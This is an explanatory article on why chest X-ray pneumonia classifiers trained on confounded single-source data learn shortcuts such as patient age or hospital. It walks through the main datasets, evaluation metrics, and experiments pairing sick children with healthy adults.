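# Batch effects and shortcut learning in chest X-ray pneumonia classifiers trained on data from a single source

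## Chest X-ray pneumonia classifiers, their datasets and their scores

A chest X-ray pneumonia classifier is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a chest X-ray and scores how likely it is to show pneumonia. Its developers test it on labelled images that they kept out of training, but a good result on such a test can mean very little. In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained a classifier on badly combined data. It reached an F1 score (a summary of right and wrong pneumonia calls, defined below) of 98.7%, but then recognised fewer than 4 in 100 healthy children as healthy.

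In one training set, all the pneumonia images came from children and all the healthy images from adults, so a network trained on it could get nearly every answer right by telling children from adults. Researchers call a difference like this between sets of images, unrelated to disease, a batch effect. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training images but is not a sign of the disease, and it stops working on images from elsewhere.

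### What pneumonia looks like on an X-ray

Pneumonia is an infection that inflames the lungs. It killed 740,180 children under five in 2019, more than any other infection, according to Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*. On an X-ray, air looks dark and denser material looks pale. When fluid fills the air sacs, a patch of lung turns white, which is called consolidation. Sometimes the airways, still full of air, show through it as dark branches. In the interstitial pattern, inflammation affects the tissue around the airways and blood vessels, and the X-ray shows only streaks, haze near the root of the lung and thickened airway walls. Bacterial pneumonia tends to cause consolidation and viral pneumonia tends to cause the interstitial pattern, but their appearances overlap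 so much that Xin, Li and Yi (2021), in *Limited generalizability of deep learning algorithm for pediatric pneumonia classification*, chose not to train their network to separate them.

Readers of chest X-rays agree fairly well about consolidation but poorly about other findings. *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, a study of 169 children's X-rays from northern England, found that a specialist's second reading differed from the first report in 22% of cases, and in 26% for children under five, mostly over patchy changes and changes near the lung root. Agreement is often measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards* reports a kappa of 0.68 for confirmed pneumonia between two readers in Kilifi, Kenya, who applied the standard. It also reports particularly low values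 for the category "other infiltrate". In *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting chest X-rays on children*, three trainee paediatricians who read 200 X-rays of wheezing children had an overall kappa of about 0.2.

Pneumonia labels in a dataset depend as much on the definition used as on who reads the X-rays. *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children* cites a large Pakistani study in which 14% of children with non-severe illness had pneumonia on their X-ray, made up of 1% with consolidation of a lobe and 13% with interstitial changes. A hospital that counted only consolidation would have labelled nearly all of that 14% healthy. Labels can therefore differ between hospitals even when the children are similar.

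### A small child's chest and an adult's

Adults who can stand usually have the X-ray taken from behind, with the chest against the plate. In this back-to-front (PA) projection, the heart lies close to the plate and its shadow is near its true size; a normal adult heart spans at most half the width of the chest. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* explains that in a front-to-back (AP) image the heart lies farther from the plate, so its shadow is larger. Small children seldom stand still against a plate, and AP images are easier to obtain from them, according to *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Paediatric Radiology.

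Shoulder and arm positions also differ. For a PA image, an adult rolls the shoulders forward, which moves the shoulder blades clear of the lungs. On AP images, the shoulder blades lie over the upper lungs, and when an infant is on its back, someone often holds its arms up beside its head.

Young children also have a relatively large heart and thymus, an immune organ behind the breastbone. For this reason, *Intrathoracic tuberculous lymphadenopathy in children* warns readers not to judge the width of the central chest in small children. The thymus shows up as a pale, sail-shaped triangle to the right of the midline and rarely appears after the age of eight, according to *Upfront Thoracic Magnetic Resonance Imaging for the Evaluation of Thymic Lesions*. A program trained only on adults cannot learn these features from its data. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Lu, Hua and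 Erdman ran models for detecting an enlarged heart on healthy children, and the models were wrong on as many as half of those under about one year old.

Other differences come from how the X-ray is taken. Children move, twist and breathe in at the wrong moment. The field of view, or how much of the body the image shows, depends on local habit. Xin and colleagues saw that X-rays from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China, showed only the chest and upper abdomen, while those of children at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often included the neck, parts of the skull and more of the abdomen. Exposure also varies. In *Radiographic patterns and severity scoring of COVID-19 pneumonia in children*, one hospital used a Fuji machine at 75–100 kilovolts for a four-year-old, and the other used a Siemens machine at 55–60 kilovolts.

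### How researchers train and test a classifier

A convolutional network's layers slide small filters across their input and record where patterns occur. Early layers detect edges and textures, later ones detect larger shapes, and a final layer turns these records into a score. Medical datasets are usually too small for learning millions of filter values from scratch, so developers start with a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs.

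Xin and colleagues used this common method. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with one that classifies an X-ray as pneumonia or no pneumonia. They then fine-tuned the network for 20 passes through the X-rays, adjusting the filter values after each small batch to move the scores towards the correct labels. To keep the network from memorising the images, they used random rotation by up to 20 degrees, cropping and mirroring. After each pass they scored the network on a validation set, a tenth of the training images. They evaluated only the best-scoring version on the test images.

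Researchers often test a classifier on images set aside at random from the same collection used for training. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026) split 5,216 images from Guangzhou this way, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The ratio of sick to healthy was 2.89, 2.89 and 2.87 to 1 in the three sets. A random split also keeps other features of the images in similar proportions. If one X-ray machine was used mostly for sicker children, that would be true in both the training and test sets, and a network that learned to recognise that machine's images would appear to diagnose pneumonia well in both.

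An internal test uses held-out images from the same source, or the same mixture of sources, as the training images. A source here means the hospital, device, period or patient group that a set of images comes from. An external test uses images from a source that played no part in training. A cue specific to the training source can fail only in an external test.

Shuffling can also put X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* kept the published split of an adult dataset to avoid this, because the files had no patient identifiers.

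### What the scores measure

Suppose a classifier scores ten children. The four with pneumonia get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4; the six healthy ones get 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the classifier reports pneumonia. At a threshold of 0.45, it reports pneumonia in five children, three of whom have it.

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of sick children called sick: 3 of 4, or 75%.
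- Specificity is the share of healthy children called healthy: 4 of 6, or 67%.
- Precision is the share of pneumonia reports that are right: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- F1 combines precision and sensitivity, as twice their product divided by their sum: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 67%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick child scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every sick child scores higher than every healthy one. Here the sick child scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875.

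Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match how often disease occurs. Of all children who score 0.8, for example, about 80% should have pneumonia. The ten scores add up to 4.7 predicted cases, fairly close to the actual 4. If every score fell to a third of its value, as might happen with images from an unfamiliar machine, the ranking would not change and the AUC would still be 0.875. But no score would reach the 0.45 threshold, so sensitivity would be zero, and the scores would add up to fewer than two predicted cases.

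*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a network trained on NIH images on images from Stanford. The network's average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), however, its sensitivity at the threshold tuned on NIH data fell from 0.424 to 0.008, although its AUC was still above 0.82.

F1 does not count the healthy people a classifier correctly recognises. In the 2026 split described above, 388 of the 523 test images show pneumonia, so a program that always answered "pneumonia" would have an F1 of 85% and a specificity of zero. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would be 74%. Mosquera (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, surveyed the literature and found that researchers tend to use measures dominated by the larger class and seldom report calibration.

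### The Guangzhou dataset

Much of the research on children's X-rays uses one collection, which Daniel Kermany and colleagues released in 2018 together with a set of eye scans. It holds 5,856 AP images of children aged one to five from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, divided into a training set and a test set.

| | Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
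| Training | 2,538 | 1,345 | 1,349 | 5,232 |
| Test | 242 | 148 | 234 | 624 |
| All | 2,780 | 1,493 | 1,583 | 5,856 |

Pneumonia images make up 74% of the training set and 62.5% of the test set. Both shares are higher than in clinics, where most children sent for a chest X-ray do not have pneumonia.

The curators removed low-quality and unreadable scans, then two physicians graded every image and a third checked the test set. Xin and colleagues point out that the curators did not report the physicians' specialty or the distribution of ages within the one-to-five range. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, add that it is unclear which clinical criteria, if any, the graders used besides the image. There is no public account of which X-ray machines produced the images. The release notes also leave it unclear whether the training and test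 X-rays come from different patients. Kermany (2018), in *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification*, stated that training and test patients were separate, but only in reference to the eye scans. The later version, Kermany (2018), *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, states this for "the images" in general but then lists only the eye-scan folders.

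The Guangzhou image files vary in size, and *Comparative Analysis of Vision Transformers and Traditional Deep Learning Approaches* (2025) reports 251 stored in colour and 4,381 in greyscale. Yao and colleagues, who work with images from a women and children's hospital in Hainan, found that the Guangzhou images are regularly positioned and centred on the lungs, and show more obvious abnormalities than routine images. Routine images show children in all postures and sometimes include the hand holding the child.

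Most users know the dataset from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests and data, where Paul Mooney posted a copy. *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) lists "Kaggle Dataset", "Paul Mooney Dataset" and "Kermany Dataset" as names for the same images. In this copy, 16 training images are in a separate validation folder. That is too few to choose between versions of a network, and some users reshuffle the images. The description that circulates with the copy gives 5,863 images, seven more than the folders contain. This wrong total makes the dataset easy to recognize. *Deep Learning-Based Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-ray Images* (2025) describes 5,863 X-rays of children aged one to five, in the same three folders, as coming from hospitals in Kolkata, but these are very probably the Guangzhou images.

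This dataset became the default for pneumonia classifiers because it was free and neatly sorted and had almost no competition. *A systematic review* (2024) counts more than 200,000 downloads of the Kaggle copy. In 2021, Xin and colleagues knew of no larger public set of children's chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children later reviewed 203 public medical imaging datasets and found that, among those with usable ages, 6,026 of 512,608 patients were children and there were 128 adult X-rays for each child's X-ray. Classifiers also get flattering scores on the dataset. Yao and colleagues cite two published classifiers with accuracies of about 96% on it, and many papers test on no other dataset.

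### The other datasets

The NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection holds 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients, with labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the images show children, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026). The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had radiologists relabel part of the collection for a 2018 pneumonia detection contest. Maleki and colleagues took their images of healthy adults from this RSNA dataset.

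VinDr-PCXR, also called PediCXR, contains 9,125 X-rays of children under ten, with a median age of about 1.7 years, from a hospital in Phu Tho, Vietnam. One radiologist labeled each image for 36 findings and 15 diagnoses (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, *PediCXR*). About two thirds of the images show nothing abnormal. The documentation is careless in places. It mentions three hospitals but names only one, and *VinDr-PCXR* (Pham, Tran and Nguyen, 2022) lists as a limitation that the set contains only adults, evidently text left over from the related adult dataset.

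The private PRF dataset, named after the Projahnmo Research Foundation, comes from outpatient clinics in rural Sylhet, Bangladesh. Its 4,776 images show children aged 3 to 35 months with suspected pneumonia, X-rayed on their backs with portable analogue units. A panel read the images using a standard protocol. Hossain and colleagues count 1,999 images with pneumonia and 2,777 without. The "normal" images therefore also come from children who were ill enough to be suspected of having pneumonia.

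### Two meanings of "single source"

Warnings about single-source training data can refer to two quite different situations. In one, each diagnosis has its own source. For example, the classifier of Maleki and colleagues was trained on X-rays of sick children from Guangzhou and healthy adults from the NIH. Source and diagnosis are completely confounded in such data, meaning that an image's source determines its label. A network could therefore reach a near-perfect internal score without detecting any sign of pneumonia.

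In the Guangzhou dataset, the images of sick and healthy children all come from one hospital, so a classifier trained on it alone cannot use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Subtler shortcuts may remain, for instance if sicker children were imaged on a different machine or were younger on average, and outsiders cannot check for these without a record of devices and exact ages. Even a network that learned real signs of pneumonia has learned them for one range of ages, one field of view and one grading standard. When it does badly on children from another hospital, the cause may be a shortcut, unfamiliar anatomy at the edge of the image, or a different definition of pneumonia, and the drop in score alone is not enough to tell which.

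## How a difference between sources becomes a diagnostic cue

### Batch effects and shortcuts

The term "batch effect" comes from molecular biology. Laboratories measure the activity of thousands of genes at once on chips called microarrays, which they process in batches. Measurements can differ between batches because the technician, the chemicals or the room temperature changed, even when the tissue is the same. Johnson, Rabinovic and Li (2007), in *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, warned that it is generally inappropriate to combine datasets without adjusting for such differences. They proposed a statistical adjustment for small batches, since the existing methods needed more than 25 samples in each.

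A batch effect mostly adds noise when every batch contains the same mix of sick and healthy tissue. But if one batch is mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, the chemistry changes along with the disease, and an analyst can easily confuse the effects of the two.

In medical imaging, Maleki and colleagues define a batch effect as occurring when someone pools data from several sources and the proportions of the diagnoses differ substantially between them. Their example is a collection in which MRI machine X scanned all the malignant tumours and machine Y all the benign ones. It combines a visible difference between the machines' images, which is the batch effect in the biologists' sense, with a link between machine and diagnosis, which is confounding. A shortcut requires both, because a classifier could not exploit the link if the machines produced indistinguishable images, and telling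 the machines apart would not help it if both had scanned the same share of malignant tumours.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used the term "shortcut learning" to connect many odd failures of neural networks. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder conditions, such as real use. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images that always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use position. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images just as well, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

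Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the decision rule that a network learns. Visible differences between sources create such an opportunity when source is confounded with diagnosis. Only tests of the trained network can show whether it uses the shortcut. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *When More is Less* that a correlation between hospital and disease in the training data does not guarantee that a model will pick it up.

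### Why training rewards the source cue

Each image x has a label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and a source s, and p(y=1|s) is the share of images from source s that are labeled pneumonia. Training adjusts the network to minimize its average loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is pneumonia and 2.30 when it is not.

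Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the NIH, where 1.2% did. They tested on 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the label rates above, about 10.3% of the combined test images would have a pneumonia label. A program that ignores the images and gives each one a 10.3% probability of pneumonia has an average loss of 0.331. A program that uses only the source of each image, giving 34.2% to those from Mount Sinai and 1.2% to those from the NIH, has an average loss of 0.224, about a third lower.

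Without any information about the image, the lowest possible expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the label, H(y). When the source s is known, it is H(y|s). The difference is the mutual information between source and label, which is zero only when p(y|s) is the same in every source. If p(y|s) differs between sources, any feature of the image x that reveals s can lower the loss.

A network that also detects real signs of disease still gains from the source. Suppose that the signs of pneumonia look alike at both hospitals. Bayes' rule then gives

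odds of pneumonia = odds at that source × likelihood ratio of the signs

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common those signs are in people with pneumonia than in people without it. Take an ambiguous X-ray with a ratio of 5. From Mount Sinai, its probability of pneumonia is 72%; from the NIH, it is 6%. Both figures are correct for the pooled data, so a network that ignored the hospital would have a higher loss than one that used it. For this reason Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, count only a network's excess reliance on a shortcut as bias. When two cues are correlated, the best possible classifier for the data also uses the weaker one to some extent.

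If source and diagnosis are completely confounded, the odds of pneumonia at each source are either zero or infinite, and signs in the lungs no longer change the predicted diagnosis. More images from the same two sources would not help, because source and diagnosis would still coincide.

A random split gives the training and test images the same p(y|s), so an internal test cannot reveal that a classifier relies on the source. A larger test set only measures performance on the same mixture more precisely. At a new hospital, all images come from one source, so the source cue cannot separate sick from healthy patients and, roughly speaking, shifts every score in the same direction. If the new images resemble those of the source with more pneumonia, the classifier labels healthy people as having pneumonia, much as Maleki and colleagues' classifier did with healthy children.

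When confounding is partial, developers can look for it in their internal test by scoring each source separately. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. This check is impossible when confounding is total, because each source contains only one diagnosis and calculating an AUC requires both sick and healthy patients.

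Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training images and does badly on held-out images from the same source. Zech and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting in their network of 6,963,081 adjustable parameters by stopping training once its validation score no longer improved. But early stopping can still select for a shortcut. The validation images came from the same mixture as the training images, so using the hospital as a cue would also have improved the validation score.

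### How well the source alone predicts pneumonia

A score that reflects only the source leaves many pairs of patients tied. The usual rule for AUC, set out in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019), is to count a tied pair as half a correctly ranked pair.

Suppose a score depends only on the source, and every image from source A gets a higher score than every image from source B. Let a be the share of sick cases that come from A, and h the share of healthy cases that come from A. A randomly chosen pair has the sick case from A and the healthy one from B with probability a(1 − h), and the score ranks that pair correctly. The pair is tied if both come from A, with probability ah, or both from B, with probability (1 − a)(1 − h). So

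AUC = a(1 − h) + ½[ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)] = ½(1 + a − h)

The two hospitals' pneumonia rates give approximately these numbers for the test images:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 | 8,388 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 | 22,062 |
| Both | 3,134 | 27,316 | 30,450 |

Mount Sinai supplies 91.5% of the images with pneumonia and 20.2% of those without it, so a model that ranks images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate should have an AUC of ½(1 + 0.915 − 0.202), or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model. The figures differ slightly because the percentages describe the hospitals' full collections, and the test images are only about a fifth of those. Networks trained on one hospital's images and tested on new images from the same hospital had lower AUCs, 0.750 and 0.802.

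The formula simplifies when the dataset has equally many sick and healthy cases, with a fraction c of the sick cases from A and the same fraction of the healthy cases from B. Then a = c and h = 1 − c, so the AUC is c. Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel, in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, built training sets like this from sick and healthy children and adults, and called them balanced, light (85%), strong (95%) and total. Predicting from the source alone would give internal AUCs of 0.5, 0.85, 0.95 and 1. A network could therefore reach an AUC of 0.95 on the strongly confounded images without learning anything about pneumonia.

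### Why networks use such cues

A network does not necessarily use every useful cue in its data. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data from two hidden quantities, a "core" that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that agreed with it no more often than that. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut's contribution larger.

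When both quantities were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. With an amplification of 64 and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased. Linear models were relatively unbiased, and a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for simplified two-layer networks, that the common ReLU nonlinearity produces this bias and that linear networks don't have it.

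They then used images that each contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more predictive.

These tasks are artificial, and the shortcut in them is never more predictive than the core cue. Pooled X-rays often lack this limit. In a badly confounded collection, the source predicts the label better than any sign in the lungs and is also easier to extract. Exposure, contrast, image processing and field of view affect the whole of every image, whether the patient is healthy or sick. The network of Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most individual regions of an image. Pneumonia, by contrast, may be a faint patch in one lung. Shrinking the image to 224 by 224 pixels, as is common, can erase such a patch but preserves overall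 brightness and framing.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment in which a shortcut became more available to the network as its correlation with the true label increased.

Training with cross-entropy adds to the problem because the correction after each image is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the source has already brought a sick child's score to 0.99, the remaining difference is 0.01, and the correction does little to teach the network what consolidation looks like. Geirhos and colleagues describe cross-entropy as encouraging networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and cite work showing that the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions.

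Compton and colleagues looked for these effects in real X-rays. Using four public collections and nine labels, they compared networks trained on images from one hospital with networks trained on images from two, and tested both on the same two hospitals. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy across four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons, the network trained on two hospitals did worse, even though its training data more closely resembled the test data.

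If the cause is a hospital shortcut, accuracy should rise for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the hospital with less, and it should fall for everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases. It is good evidence for the shortcut, because a network that had only become more inclined to answer "healthy" would have gained accuracy on healthy patients at both hospitals. Results for pneumonia rarely improved and often worsened by a large margin, while results for an enlarged heart almost always improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital cue, but they did not test this explanation directly.

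### Shortcuts inside one hospital

Departments within one hospital can act as separate sources. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines made by Konica Minolta, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A network identified the correct department for every test image. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only afterwards, when they inspected the images manually. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for portable images from the wards and 32.8% for those from the emergency department.

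All the conditions for a shortcut were present, but the department would have been a weak cue. The wards supplied 28,841 images and the emergency department 2,235, so about 94% of the sick cases and 92% of the healthy ones came from the wards. By the formula above, the department alone gives an AUC of 0.51. Even with equally many images from each department, it would be only 0.54. A machine or ward could explain a near-perfect score by itself only if it supplied nearly all the sick cases and hardly any healthy ones. The Guangzhou dataset's device records are missing, so this can't be ruled out there, though nothing in the Mount Sinai figures makes it likely. A weaker link between source and diagnosis could still add to a score that rests mainly on real signs of pneumonia.

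Some misleading cues come from medical practice and exist at many hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is easier to see on the X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects tubes may pass an external test, because other hospitals use tubes too, but miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Zech and colleagues raise the same worry about portable X-ray machines and pneumonia, since doctors use these machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. An external test can reveal a misleading cue only if the link between the cue and the disease differs between hospitals.

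### Failing elsewhere without a shortcut

A classifier can also perform worse at a new hospital without using any shortcut, for example because the mix of patients is different. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients who were too unstable to move, while all those from Indiana University, the third hospital system in the study, came from outpatients. Mild pneumonia is harder to see than severe pneumonia, and healthy-looking lungs are easier to tell from pneumonia than lungs with other diseases are. The AUC can therefore go up or down even if the network processes every image in the same way.

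When pneumonia is less common, a smaller share of a classifier's positive results are correct, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both are 80%, positive results are correct 68% of the time where 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, but only 5% of the time where 1.2% do.

Hospitals can also differ in what they label as pneumonia, which changes p(y|x), the probability of a label given the image. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that this matters more than changes in the images. When they compared the NIH's pneumonia labels with newer labels for the same images, the F1 score was as low as 10%. Classifiers trained elsewhere did poorly on NIH pneumonia but well on pneumonia in other datasets, which is hard to explain unless the NIH labels are unusual.

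Cohen and colleagues' broader argument is less secure. They reason that a change in the images alone would not explain why more than half of the findings transferred well while the rest varied. But such a change need not affect every finding equally. For example, an enlarged heart may still be visible after a change of machine that hides a faint patch of pneumonia.

Finally, the best threshold can change even if the ranking of patients does not. Cohen and colleagues describe a classifier whose best threshold is 0.5 on NIH images and might be 0.8 on images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Across the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied, the calibration slope, which is 1 when observed disease rates rise in step with predicted ones, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. Developers can correct this kind of shift by choosing a new threshold on a sample of local images, but that cannot fix a network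 that ranked patients by their source, because at the new hospital that ranking no longer separates the sick from the healthy.

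## Experiments that drew sick and healthy images from different age groups

In early 2022, two teams published experiments on what networks learn from confounded data. Both used chest X-rays of the Guangzhou children and the RSNA adults, and deliberately linked age group to diagnosis. Because they created this confounding themselves, they knew how strong it was, which is rarely possible with datasets that other people have assembled.

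### Sick children and healthy adults

Maleki and colleagues, writing in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to show how common errors in method inflate a model's scores. To illustrate batch effects, they combined every pneumonia image from the training folder of the Guangzhou dataset with normal adult X-rays from the RSNA dataset, and called the result Batch x-ray. They kept the X-rays of healthy Guangzhou children for a separate test.

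| | Pneumonia | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou children | 3,883, in the mixed dataset | 1,349, in the separate test |
| RSNA adults | not used | 8,851, in the mixed dataset |

On held-out images from the mixed dataset, their network had an accuracy of 99.7%, a precision of 97.9%, a recall of 99.5% and an F1 score of 98.7%. They then tested it on the 1,349 healthy children. It classified about 52 of them (3.86%) correctly and labeled the remaining 1,300 or so as having pneumonia.

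Maleki and colleagues call these healthy children an external dataset, but the children come from the same hospital and the same curated collection as the pneumonia images used in training. This makes the test more informative than an external one, because a new hospital's machines or labelling rules cannot explain a failure. The network had already been trained on thousands of X-rays of children from Guangzhou, graded by the same physicians, and the main difference was that these children were healthy. A network that had learned what pneumonia looks like would have classified most of them as healthy. This one classified nearly all of them as sick, as would be expected if it had learned to tell Guangzhou children from American adults.

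By contrast, the network reported pneumonia in fewer than 1 in 100 of the healthy adults in the internal test, judging from its precision and recall.

### What the design leaves out

Maleki and colleagues trained no control model for this experiment, although they did for their other training errors. For example, when they let image patches from one patient's tissue slides fall into both the training and the test set, they also trained a model with each patient's patches kept together, and found that the error had raised the F1 score by 21.8%. The obvious control for the batch-effect network would have been the same network trained on sick and healthy images from both sources. Without that baseline for the 3.86%, a reader cannot tell how many of these children the network would have recognised if it had been trained properly.

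The separate test also contains only healthy children, so it measures specificity among children but not sensitivity or AUC. Suppose the network gave healthy children scores around 0.8 and sick children scores around 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5 it would call every child sick, but it would still rank the children almost perfectly. Maleki and colleagues could have checked this without collecting new images. The 3,883 and 1,349 images add up to the 5,232 in the Guangzhou training folder, so the test folder, with 390 sick and 234 healthy children, was still available.

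The internal scores do not fit the dataset as described. With a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 97.9%, a network would miss 5 of every 1,000 pneumonia images and raise about 21 false alarms, for a total of about 26 errors. An accuracy of 99.7% means 3 errors per 1,000 images of any kind, so the test set must have had almost 9,000 images for every 1,000 with pneumonia. Pneumonia images would then make up about 11% of the test set, or between 9% and 14% allowing for rounding. They make up 30% of the mixed dataset (3,883 of 12,734), and at that share the accuracy would have been 99.2%.

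The main text does not describe this network's architecture or how its images were split, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Perhaps the test set contained fewer pneumonia images than a random split would give, or one of the four figures is wrong. The gap matters little for the conclusion, because whichever share is right, the network recognised over 99% of healthy adults and under 4% of healthy children.

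Maleki and colleagues also seem to have trained this network only once. They repeated their smaller models 100 times but reported a single training run for the deep networks that read tissue slides, citing the computation required. They list the choice of architectures, the sample size and the image resolution as limitations, but not the missing control.

### The same two datasets in seven mixtures

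Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues effectively ran the missing control, along with experiments at several levels of confounding between it and total confounding of age with disease. They sorted the images into four groups, children and adults with and without pneumonia, and randomly reduced each group to 1,584 images, the size of the smallest. They set aside a tenth of the images, drawn equally from the four groups, as a test set and built seven training mixtures from the rest.

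In the balanced mixture, sick children, healthy children, sick adults and healthy adults each supplied a quarter of the images. In the totally confounded mixtures, all the sick patients came from one age group and all the healthy ones from the other. In the partly confounded mixtures, 95% or 85% of the images followed that pattern. Each confounded mixture came in two versions, one with mostly or all of the sick patients being children and one with adults instead. Starting from pretrained networks, the team trained on each mixture for 15 epochs and held back a fifth of the images as an internal test set. They ran every experiment five times, with a different random fifth each time, for each of three architectures: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet 1.1.

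They call the balanced test set external, but its images come from the same two sources as the training images. The only difference is that source and diagnosis are no longer linked. The machines, ages and labelling rules stay the same, so any gap between the internal and balanced scores must come from that link or from chance.

The paper evidently swaps its counts of children with and without pneumonia. It lists 4,273 without pneumonia and 1,584 with it, while Morton, in *Can adult-based AI models apply to pediatric chest x-ray imaging?*, gives 1,583 normal and 4,273 pneumonia images for the same dataset. The swap does no harm because the team cut every group to the same size.

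The more confusing slip is that the two versions of each confounded mixture seem to have switched order between the design table and the results table. In the design table, the first version has mainly sick children. In the results table, the networks with the matching names recognise every healthy child but miss many sick ones, from 23% in the 85% mixture to over 99% under total confounding. Networks trained mainly on healthy children and sick adults would behave this way. The table below therefore matches the networks to the versions by their behaviour, and gives the ResNet-50 results on the balanced test set. "Cleared" is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the network called healthy, and "found" is the share of patients with pneumonia whom it called sick.

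| Training mixture | Children: AUC | Cleared | Found | Adults: AUC | Cleared | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.989 | 96.9% | 88.0% | 0.770 | 66.0% | 75.3% |
| Sick mainly children, 85% | 0.990 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.732 | 98.7% | 3.8% |
| Sick mainly children, 95% | 0.980 | 85.5% | 96.8% | 0.696 | 99.4% | 1.3% |
| Sick all children | 0.765 | 3.8% | 100% | 0.535 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Sick mainly adults, 85% | 0.989 | 100% | 77.2% | 0.748 | 23.3% | 96.2% |
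| Sick mainly adults, 95% | 0.983 | 100% | 59.5% | 0.684 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Sick all adults | 0.812 | 100% | 0.6% | 0.555 | 0% | 100% |

The row in which all the sick are children repeats the experiment of Maleki and colleagues, with nearly the same result. The network classified 3.8% of healthy children as healthy, compared with 3.86% in their experiment. In the balanced row, a network trained on an unconfounded mixture of the same two datasets classified 96.9% of healthy children as healthy, so confounding accounts for almost the whole failure. The close agreement between the two experiments is partly luck, because 3.8% is 6 of 159 children, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

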